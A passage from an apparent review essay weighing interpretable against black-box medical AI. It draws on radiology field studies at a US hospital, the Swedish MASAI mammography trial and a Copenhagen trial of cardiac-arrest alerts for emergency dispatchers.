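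Recent work mostly supports Rudin on tabular data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when the dataset is small. The paper also reports that boosted trees, a family that includes LogitBoost, generally beat neural networks on tabular data, so a developer who wants to know how much accuracy she loses by using an interpretable model should compare it with boosted trees as well. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. A modern form of additive model was one of the two most accurate methods for predicting quantities. That comparison helps a developer choose between interpretable models, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy she loses by refusing a black box.

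Additive models do worse when the result depends on how several factors combine. Caruana's extreme example is parity. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of three switches are up. Knowing the positions of one or two switches doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, so no sum of scores for single switches and pairs can predict it. Few medical outcomes are like this, but *Localised Architectures* confirms that additive models lose performance on data where such combinations dominate.

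Photographs are a harder case because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin's answer is a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons are the actual calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. A doctor could see which earlier scan a network had matched to her patient's, though not necessarily why the two had scored as similar. Grote thinks that simple models may not be feasible for much of medicine, but he is more hopeful about designs like this one, which combine a deep network with parts that people can interpret. Recent measurements of how much accuracy interpretable models lose on images and text are hard to find, so the good results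 on tables shouldn't reassure a hospital buying software to read scans.

Rudin also makes a weaker proposal that would help here. Anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A company might not try hard to build a good interpretable rival to its own product, but others could then challenge the accuracy it reported for that rival.

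### A less accurate model that doctors use better

Even where a black box is more accurate, patients may not be better off with it, because doctors may reject its advice. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people keep rejecting a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is most common among experts and people who have seen the program make a mistake, and when the program seems opaque.

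Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases, a black box in 90% and an interpretable model in 88%. If she follows the black box in half of her cases and her own judgement in the rest, she will be right 85% of the time. If she follows the interpretable model in four cases out of five, she will be right 86.4% of the time. She will do better with the interpretable model, despite its lower accuracy, as long as she follows it in more than 62.5% of cases.

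Hatherley and colleagues add that accuracy isn't always what doctors want most. In one study they describe, some pathologists only wanted a program to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For that purpose, knowing why the program marked an area may be more useful than having it mark every area correctly. Even if doctors' preference for systems they understand is a prejudice, developers may have to respect it to get doctors to use their products.

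This is a good reply to a rule that always puts accuracy first. It is a weaker argument for choosing interpretable models, because doctors may come to take sound advice in other ways, such as by training with the program or seeing its results on their own past patients. Patients may also see the matter differently. Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

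The figures also assume that the doctor follows the model equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, but she needs to overrule it when it is wrong and follow it otherwise. A specialist who saw the negative score for asthma would know to overrule the pneumonia model. But a junior doctor might conclude from the same graph that asthma protects people in some way she hadn't learned about, and send the patient home with more confidence than before.

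## Radiologists at a US hospital and three tools that gave no reasons

In January 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues began observing radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. They wanted to know what experts do when a black-box tool's result differs from their own judgment.

A radiologist doesn't need to know how her computer displays a scan, just as a driver doesn't need to understand the gearbox. But "this spot is a nodule" is a knowledge claim, meaning a statement presented as true, and it may conflict with her own judgment that the spot is a blood vessel. She has to reconcile the two claims in one report, sign it, and answer for it if the patient has cancer. In the researchers' view, the problem arises when she has to do this without knowing why the tool labeled the spot a nodule.

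A disagreement with a colleague is easier to settle than one with a tool. Neither radiologist can put everything she knows into words, but they trained in the same field, and one can ask the other what she saw. Nobody could question the tools at Urbanside in this way. Lebovitz and colleagues draw on earlier research on teamwork, which found that experts who combine their knowledge have to understand each other and be willing to change their minds.

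The researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours in three departments, which used AI to look for lung cancer, look for breast cancer and estimate children's bone age. They observed 40 radiologists making over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews, 12 of them formal. Many of the radiologists were teaching students, so they often explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers also watched them work without the tools, for example when the software failed.

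All three tools used neural networks and gave no reasons for their results. Published studies reported that the tools performed about as well as radiologists. In each department, the radiologist formed her own opinion before looking at the tool's result.

### Lung scans

Chest radiologists look for nodules, small white spots that are usually harmless but may be cancer. A computed tomography (CT) scan shows the chest as a series of thin slices, and one scan can contain hundreds of white spots that are normal tissue or bone. A blood vessel seen end-on looks much like a nodule. To tell them apart, the radiologist scrolls through the neighbouring slices, because a vessel continues from one to the next and a nodule stops abruptly. She can also change the contrast or look at older scans. One radiologist stopped worrying about a 3-millimetre nodule when she found it at the same size on a scan from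 five years earlier. But ribs can also obscure nodules, and the radiologists often worried that they had missed some.

When the radiologist clicked an icon, the screen jumped to a slice on which the tool had circled a spot. In most of the cases the researchers observed, the tool's findings differed from the radiologist's. Sometimes the tool had left out a nodule she had found, but more often it had circled something she had not picked out. One radiologist asked how the tool determined that one spot was a nodule and another wasn't, but it showed her nothing that would answer the question.

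The chest radiologists responded by going back to the scan. The tool had circled three spots that one of them, Dr. T, hadn't flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Dr. F looked at two unexpected circles and decided they marked bits of bone. He overruled the tool, but checking its marks made him more confident in his report.

Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks AI interrogation practices, meaning whatever experts do to relate a tool's claim to their own. After interrogating a claim, an expert may overrule it, agree with it, or combine it with her own view to form a new one. The researchers call the result engaged augmentation, because the expert weighs the tool's claim and may change her mind.

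This took extra time, but the chest radiologists thought it was worth it. One afternoon, when the tool's results failed to load, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and put the scan aside while she waited. She eventually wrote her report without the tool, but reluctantly, explaining that it occasionally found something real that she had looked at and ignored.

### Mammograms

Breast radiologists at Urbanside each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. They searched eight views of the breasts for small white patches among white and grey tissue, which one radiologist compared to looking for a snowball in a snowstorm. They found it even harder to decide whether a patch was malignant. Its shape and edges might look harmless while the patient's family history or genes suggested otherwise, and colleagues often disagreed about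 the same image.

The tool placed a star on a suspicious mass, a triangle on suspicious calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer), and a plus sign where it found both. It disagreed with the radiologists in the large majority of cases, mostly by marking additional areas. One radiologist couldn't see why it had marked some calcifications and not others that looked identical to her.

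Here the radiologists usually glanced at the marks and moved on. "I blow so many things off," one said. After years of seeing the tool mark scars and harmless calcium, most thought it only added a step, although some found it useful for very dense breasts. They also disregarded it when it didn't mark an area that worried them. One said you couldn't call off a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked the tissue.

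Time was an obvious obstacle, since an extra minute for each of 100 patients would add an hour and forty minutes to the day. But a quick dismissal wasn't necessarily careless. One radiologist ignored a mark because she had already seen the same mass on images from a couple of years before. Lebovitz and colleagues count checking older scans among the chest radiologists' interrogation practices, so the two departments may have differed partly in how long they spent checking and whether they did it before or after seeing the tool's mark.

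### Bone age

Doctors ask for a bone age when a child's growth or puberty is delayed, partly to decide whether to offer daily injections of growth hormone. The radiologist compares one X-ray of the child's hand with the standard pictures in a textbook, which has one for each year of age. She picks the closest match, then uses a table to see whether it falls within the normal range for the child's real age. The radiologists considered this a fairly simple task and were keen to have a computer help with it.

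The tool automatically wrote its estimate into the draft report. It roughly agreed with the radiologist, Dr. D, in about a third of cases. Its answers also came in a form she didn't use, such as "11 years 8 months". The textbook has pictures of hands at 11 and 12 but nothing in between, and Dr. D said that if someone asked how she knew the answer was 11 years and 8 months, she wouldn't be able to tell them.

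In one case Dr. D thought a boy's bone age was between 8 and 9, and the tool put it closer to 10. She went back to the same X-ray and textbook to find out why, found nothing new, and kept her own answer. Lebovitz and colleagues report that this was typical, and that the bone-age radiologists rarely changed their minds.

Many of these disagreements may have mattered less than they seemed to. In published tests, the tool had agreed with paediatric radiologists in over 95% of cases on whether a bone age was normal or abnormal. Suppose the normal range extends two years either side of a child's real age. If the boy is 9, 8½ and nearly 10 are both normal, so it makes no difference who is right. If he is 11, 8½ is abnormal and nearly 10 is normal, so the same disagreement could affect whether he is treated. The radiologist could have worked out which disagreements were worth pursuing without any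 explanation of the tool.

Lebovitz and colleagues describe the breast and bone-age departments as cases of unengaged "augmentation", in which experts either ignore the tool or accept its answer without much thought. They argue that this is much closer to automation. That is fair when a doctor accepts whatever the tool reports, since its output then determines the decision. But it doesn't fit most of the breast radiologists, who ignored the tool, so their patients got the same diagnoses they would have got without AI.

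### Checking the lung instead of the tool

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest radiologists engaged with their tool. It helped with something they were very unsure about, they were under less time pressure than the breast radiologists, and CT scans gave them much more to examine than a single X-ray did. The three departments differed in all these ways at once, so the study can't show which mattered most.

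The kind of claim each tool made probably mattered too. A circle on a CT scan shows the radiologist where to look, and the scan contains most of what she needs to check whether a nodule is there. The chest radiologists found out whether the tool was right without finding out why it had circled a spot. A star on a mammogram marks tissue that the tool has classified as malignant, and looking again often leaves the radiologist as unsure as before, so she may need a biopsy to find out. The bone-age estimate didn't point to any part of the hand, so the radiologist couldn't tell where to look.

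The review *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* summarizes the Urbanside study as showing that explainability is necessary, though not sufficient, for clinicians to engage with AI. This overlooks the chest radiologists, who engaged with a tool that explained nothing. Lebovitz and colleagues make the weaker claim that explanations may enable experts to engage with a tool but don't guarantee it. Experts also need the time and the willingness to consider the explanations.

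They also say that interrogation does not replace explainability, and they urge developers to keep building tools that people can understand. For example, they learned from published papers that the bone-age tool's algorithm could produce a heat map, but Urbanside had not installed this feature. The map would have addressed the radiologists' question about which bones the tool relied on. Dr. D relied most on the bones nearest the fingertips, and she said that she and her colleagues might disagree with a tool that relied on the wrist.

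The map might not have settled the disagreement, though. Dr. D also said that endocrinologists, the doctors who treat growth disorders, prefer the bones closer to the wrist, and that these probably reflect overall growth better. If the map had shown that the tool used those bones, she would have understood why its answer differed from hers but still not known which answer was right.

Interrogation is also limited to the marks that the tool makes. Radiologists were relieved when neither they nor the tool found a nodule, and one felt "very comfortable" reporting a clear scan. But, as with Ross's agreeing models, the agreement is much weaker evidence if the radiologist and the tool tend to make the same mistakes. If both miss a nodule behind a rib, the tool draws no circle to make the radiologist look again.

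### The research leader who saw no need to explain

A leader of AI research at Urbanside told Lebovitz and colleagues, "I don't think you need to do any explaining." This person thought users would be fine with the uncertainty as long as the hospital showed that a tool performed well. The researchers reply that this view is out of touch with how professionals work.

The research leader's view was a poor predictor of what the hospital's own radiologists did. All three tools had good published results, but two of the departments made little use of theirs. The research leader could reasonably reply that the breast and chest radiologists may have been judging performance after all, using their own cases instead of published ones. The breast radiologists had years of experience with a tool that kept marking harmless tissue, and the chest radiologists had seen theirs find real nodules. *Radiologists'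 Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* found that radiologists were most confident in a tool when someone had tested it on local data, rating their confidence at 9.3 out of 10 on average. Urbanside might have persuaded more of its staff by testing the tools on its own patients and showing them the results.

Even then, overall performance may be little help to a doctor when she and the tool disagree. Suppose that a question has a yes-or-no answer, that the doctor is right in a share *a* of cases and the tool in a share *b*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the tool is right is

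*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

If the two are equally accurate, this is always 50%, whether both are right 70% of the time or 99% of the time. So if she knows only that the tool performs as well as a radiologist, she has no basis for choosing between its answer and her own.

If the tool is right 95% of the time and she is right 90% of the time, the tool will be right in 68% of their disagreements. If she knows nothing else, she has good reason to side with it. But the 68% is an average over all their disagreements, including those where she can see that the tool has marked a piece of rib. A doctor who can recognize such mistakes should do better than one who always defers, which is why the chest radiologists went back to the scan.

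### Which department made better decisions

Lebovitz and colleagues did not follow the patients, so they can't say which department made the best diagnoses. When Dr. T added two nodules to his report, he may have caught an early cancer or sent a healthy patient for needless scans.

In at least one case, the breast department's tool might have helped. A radiologist asked a woman to come back for more images because of an area that the tool hadn't marked. A week later, a colleague looked at the new images and judged the area benign. Trusting the tool might have spared the woman the visit, but nobody knows whether she stayed healthy.

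Studies in which researchers know the right answers give some idea of what doctors lose by ignoring such tools. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 174 (55%) of the 319 readings where it disagreed with consultants, and in 67% of those where it disagreed with junior doctors. When the AI suspected cancer and the consultant didn't, the AI was right in 157 readings and wrong in 79.

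This seems to count heavily against the breast radiologists at Urbanside, but the Singapore study included far more cancers than a screening clinic would see. The 319 disagreements were about 16% of the consultants' readings, so there were roughly 2,000 readings, and at least 223 of them, or 11%, were of cancers. If the error rates were the same in a clinic where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, at most about 9% of the marks that a consultant disagreed with would be right. She would be correct to think that nearly all of them were false, but she would miss some cancers if she dismissed them all without looking.

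Other studies favour the radiologists. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested AI on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones break easily. In 86 instances at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them. Five radiologists who agree are more likely to be right than one doctor at Urbanside on her own, but the result still shows that doctors would be wrong to assume the machine is usually right when they disagree with it. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers have to follow them, as they have done in trials of breast screening.

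### Reasons a doctor can argue with

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue for transparency in a way that applies to the problem at Urbanside. The three work on medical ethics at the National University of Singapore, and Savulescu is also at Oxford. They say that most defenders of transparent AI focus on what doctors owe to patients, while their own interest is in what transparency does for the doctor. In their account, a doctor engages critically with a model when she treats it somewhat as she would a colleague. She considers how its reasons bear on her own, then keeps or changes her view.

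In their main example, a doctor favours one treatment and an AI model recommends another. If the model is transparent, she can see that it gave weight to the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a disease she had overlooked. She changes her mind and will remember the link when she sees similar patients.

If the model is a black box with a better record than human doctors, she can either keep to her own choice, which is probably worse for the patient, or follow the model without knowing what was wrong with her reasoning. Lim and colleagues think she may lose some of her integrity if she follows it. They cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that people become alienated from their own actions when they have to act against their convictions. She also can't fully account for her decision afterwards if all she can say is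 that an accurate model recommended it.

The harm to the doctor's integrity seems overstated. Family doctors often follow specialists' advice that they can't fully assess, and few people would think they had betrayed their convictions. The doctor's real disadvantage with the black box is that she can't question it as she could a specialist.

The chest radiologists at Urbanside disagreed with a black box every day and mostly avoided this dilemma by examining the spot themselves. The dilemma is harder when a doctor has no such check. Doctors choosing a treatment often have none, because no scan can show in advance which of two drugs would work better for a patient. Transparency is therefore likely to be more valuable for treatment recommendations than for finding nodules.

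Lim and colleagues also argue that doctors can learn from a transparent model. In one study they cite, researchers used AI to predict outcomes for patients whose hearts had stopped and who were on a machine that pumped oxygen-rich blood through their bodies. The AI linked the outcomes to creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys work, and this led to a new score for deciding who should have the treatment. They say an accurate model's reasoning is worth studying because the model is so often right.

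The pneumonia model is an awkward example for this argument, because a doctor who believed what it showed about asthma would have learned something false. Lim and colleagues do say that researchers should investigate why creatinine is linked to outcomes. So a transparent model often gives a doctor a hypothesis, which she is unlikely to have time to test between patients.

Muralidharan and colleagues raise an objection by imagining an AI that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a man called Hal, partly because he plays badminton. It is hard to see what Hal or his doctor could do with that reason. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may stand for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. This reply isn't very convincing. The doctor should have that conversation whatever the AI recommends, and she would only be guessing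 that badminton stands for anything, when it could equally be an accident of the data.

They have a better answer to the suggestion that a second program could supply good medical arguments for each recommendation, whether or not the first program had used them. They compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. He would defend the bad ones as persuasively as the good ones, so listening to him wouldn't help a patient tell good decisions from bad. They therefore count a post hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works, and they leave open whether anyone can produce such explanations for the most accurate models.

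They conclude only that transparency is one reason to prefer a model, which a hospital has to weigh against others, such as accuracy. Transparency matters less in an emergency, when a doctor may not have time to consider the model's reasons. The breast radiologists were similarly short of time even in routine work.

### What radiologists want to know

For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI every day to read chest X-rays, and 10 experts who develop such systems. Several radiologists described a routine very like the one at Urbanside's chest department. They read the X-ray, form an opinion, look at the AI's result, and go back to any spot where the two differ. One compared it to a spot-the-difference game.

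These radiologists read flat X-rays, like the bone-age team. That makes it less likely that the bone-age team failed to engage with its tool only because an X-ray gives a doctor less to examine than a CT scan. The chest X-ray systems marked places on the image that the radiologists could check.

The radiologists wanted to know why the model had flagged a particular spot, how confident it was, and what kinds of finding it tended to get wrong. They didn't expect to understand the whole model. They had learned from using it, for example, that it sometimes mistook nipples or heart monitor wires for disease, and they could dismiss those marks at once. A hospital could give new staff a list of such errors without explaining the network.

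Most of them valued heat maps and confidence scores, but one of the AI experts warned that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heat map highlights the right place. Interviews are also limited as evidence, because people may describe a more careful routine than the one they follow. One radiologist said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong, because they are afraid to argue with it.

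### Five years with a heat map

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used hospital records to see what radiologists did over a longer period. The AI tool they studied looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large academic health system introduced it at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the tool finds a clot, it shows an orange alert and a preview of the relevant slice, with a heat map over the suspicious area. The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and a little over half of the scans were done after the tool was introduced.

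Radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it found one. They rejected about 30% of its alerts in the first year but only about 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or they may have fallen into automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine and stop checking.

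The heat map doesn't seem to have made everyone engage with the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had data on how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the marked image before signing a report. The quarter of radiologists who did this most often did so for only 45% of alerts on average, and the quarter who did it least often for 8%. Perhaps many of the clots were so obvious on the scan that radiologists didn't need the map.

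The radiologists who looked at the smallest share of marked images and those who looked at the largest both accepted about 81% of the tool's alerts, while those who looked at 26% of the images accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked least were bypassing the tool and those who looked most were finding reasons to reject its mistakes. This is plausible, but cursor positions don't show what the radiologists were thinking.

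Repeat scans offer a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the tool was right. Among patients scanned again within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting an alert, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot on the new scan in 65% of cases, and both found one in 31%. Judging by the percentages, this was probably only about 26 patients, and a clot can form or dissolve in a month. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the tool, but the mix of patients they scanned had also changed, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have not yet estimated the tool's own effect.

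The fall in rejected alerts could therefore be good or bad news. Suppose 88 of every 100 alerts are right. A radiologist who rejects 12 may be rejecting the 12 false ones, or 6 false ones and 6 real clots. The hospital could find out which alerts were false by asking a panel of radiologists to reread a sample of the scans without seeing the tool's results. If its staff now accept a larger share of the false alerts than they did in the first year, they have probably stopped checking.

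## Two randomized trials: breast screening in Sweden and emergency calls in Copenhagen

The strictest way to judge a black box by its results is the kind of prospective trial London asked for, with the tool's use assigned at random. Researchers have run such trials on two neural networks that gave no reasons for their outputs. One scored mammograms in Sweden, and the other monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Both networks detected cases that people missed, but only the Swedish trial found a clear benefit.

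### A score that decided how many people looked

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Two readers find more cancers than one, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a commercial program called Transpara could pick out the scans that needed a second reader.

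Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of scans at each level. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, each with a score from 1 to 98. The last column shows how often the radiologists found cancer among the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

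| Score | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 1 in 5,000 scans |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 1 in 14 |

The radiologist could see the score from the start, but she read the scan without the marks and switched them on only at the end. She had instructions to call the woman back for more tests if the scan was in the 1% with the highest scores, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The program showed no reason for a score of 10 or for a mark, and the radiologists always made the final decision.

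Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologist. They expected her to raise fewer false alarms if she knew that cancer was very rare among the scans she was reading, and to miss fewer cancers if she knew it was common. The score showed her roughly how likely cancer was, but not how the program had reached that result.

### What the Swedish trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, the false positives (women called back who did not have cancer) and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues,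 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
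| False positives | 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 1.4% (1.3–1.6) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |

The number of readings fell by 44%, because more than nine in ten scans in the AI group had only one reader. Even so, the radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, an increase of 29% (9% to 51%). The number of false positives was nearly the same, 772 with AI and 765 without it, a ratio of 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11).

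The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. AI-supported screening met that criterion, but the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity as calculated here goes up whenever radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if some of those cancers would never have made anyone ill. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so the sensitivities are 338 / (338 + 82) and 262 / (262 + 93). With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden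 for at least two years. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but it may also lead to unnecessary treatment for others.

The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about whether the extra cancers were dangerous. AI-supported screening found no more of the low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are among the most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 cases against 67. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the extra cancers as a sign of benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should provide better evidence, because if the extra cancers were dangerous, fewer advanced ones should turn up among the women who had AI-supported screening.

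### What MASAI shows about explanation

MASAI is good evidence that experts can benefit from a tool that gives no reasons. It can't show whether reasons would have helped them more, because no group of radiologists received any. It also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks, and a mark is arguably a small part of an explanation, since it shows where the program found something suspicious.

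The radiologists didn't simply follow the program's ratings. It put 655 scans in its highest-risk group, and Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women, or about 255. If they had called back the other 400, false positives could have risen by about half. The breast radiologists at Urbanside also dismissed most of their tool's marks. MASAI suggests that a hospital can benefit from a tool even when its staff do this, provided they accept the right marks.

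The trial also shows how long it can take for results to reveal a weakness. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, although with AI they found more of most other types. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues considered whether the program tends to give them low scores. An earlier study did not support this, and the gap could easily be due to chance (the ratio is 0.77, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.23). Finding out whether the program tends to give lobular cancers low scores would take a much larger trial, unless someone could establish what the network responds to in an image.

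The evidence also comes from one version of the program, used by 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one centre with one make of mammography machine. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Even if this is an improvement, radiologists used to the older version may have to relearn what a 10 usually means. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them. This would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists respond to them.

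### Listening for cardiac arrest

When someone's heart stops at home, the person who calls for help may have to start chest compressions, and often needs a dispatcher to tell them to. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, note that each minute without compressions lowers the chance of successful resuscitation, and that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes. Region Hovedstaden, the health care authority for the Copenhagen area, counted about 1,300 cardiac arrests a year. In about 230 of them, neither the caller nor the dispatcher recognized the arrest.

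The system in Copenhagen was meant to reduce that number. As *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes it, one network transcribed the call, and a classifier then estimated the probability that it was about a cardiac arrest, updating the estimate every second. When the probability passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert did not show the probability or the words that had triggered it.

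Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared the system with the dispatchers on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were about confirmed arrests:

| | System | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

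Blomberg and colleagues ran the trial on calls that the system had flagged as possible cardiac arrests. They randomly assigned each call to have the alert shown to the dispatcher or hidden. They then excluded the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started compressions, and analysed the remaining 654 arrests.

Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took an average of 1.71 minutes to recognize an arrest with alerts and 1.70 without. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

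The system did about as well on live calls as it had on old recordings, but dispatchers who used it did not clearly do better than those who didn't. Its sensitivity was therefore a poor guide to its benefit, which supports Ferrario and colleagues' view that the expert and the program should be assessed together. A year after the trial's results came out, Amann and colleagues described the system as still in use.

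### How dispatchers responded to the alerts

Amann and colleagues write that the dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. The recognition rates only weakly support this, because the trial left little room for improvement. Dispatchers who saw no alert missed only 32 of their 336 arrests, so following every alert could have raised the rate by at most 9.5 percentage points. Yet Blomberg and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10 points, the margin by which the system had outperformed dispatchers in an earlier study.

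A smaller benefit is still possible. Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the alert group, and would have missed about 30 at the rate in the group without alerts. A standard calculation from these counts puts the true effect of the alerts between 1.6 percentage points worse and 6.8 percentage points better.

The timing is better evidence that the alerts had little influence. An alert typically came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognized the arrest, so dispatchers could have saved time on nearly every call. But dispatchers who saw the alert recognized the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those whose alerts were hidden recognized it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared.

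Blomberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. They say in hindsight that they should have given the dispatchers more training. They also note that the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they could have learned from the alerts and done better on the other calls, which would hide some of the system's benefit. They also want to reduce false alarms, which *Cardiac Arrest*, a 2025 review of technology for treating the condition, highlights from their findings too.

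The false alarms were a bigger problem than the 17.8% in the table suggests. Many alerts made no practical difference because the dispatcher had already recognized an arrest or was sending the full emergency response anyway. Across both groups, following every alert would have caught 54 arrests that dispatchers missed, but would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 other calls that hadn't received one. So when an alert would have changed what a dispatcher did, it was right only about 3% of the time (54 in 1,573).

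Following such alerts makes sense if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as sending a full response needlessly. It may well be, since the patient will probably die without compressions, and the extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. But a dispatcher who found out how her calls ended would have seen that nearly all of these conflicting alerts were wrong. She could reasonably have come to distrust them, even though following them would have been better for patients.

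### Would reasons have helped the dispatchers?

Amann and colleagues approached this question by imagining two futures for the system, one where it remained a black box and one where it explained its alerts. They drew on four workshops with specialists in medicine, computer science and social science, as well as Blomberg and Christensen, who helped initiate the system and co-wrote the paper. They didn't test any explanations on dispatchers.

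They suspect that the dispatchers didn't trust the system, partly because of its false alarms and partly because it gave no reasons. They consider one remedy, LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction to estimate which parts of the input mattered most. It could highlight the words that most influenced an alert. For example, a caller might say that her husband is breathing but making a snoring noise. Gasping, which can be a sign of cardiac arrest, can sound like snoring. If the screen highlighted "snoring", the dispatcher might realize that she had overlooked something important.

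Amann and colleagues argue that without such help, a dispatcher can only follow or ignore the alert. In their view, the system then largely determines her decision rather than supporting it, while she remains responsible for the outcome.

Amann and colleagues themselves report that the protocol told dispatchers to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. This let dispatchers check the alert without knowing what caused it, much as the chest radiologists at Urbanside checked a circled spot by looking at the lung. An explanation could still help by suggesting a better question, but dispatchers were not as helpless without one as Amann and colleagues imply.

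An explanation might also slow her down. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* notes that detailed explanations conflict with the need for speed in emergencies. A dispatcher with an advantage of only 20 seconds would lose half of it by spending 10 seconds reading highlighted phrases. The highlights might also be wrong, and Amann and colleagues want developers to validate them before dispatchers rely on them. They see no good argument against including explanations that are sound, validated and easy to understand, but acknowledge that these are hard to produce for a neural network. They oppose both a general legal requirement for explanations and any general ban on particular kinds of algorithm.

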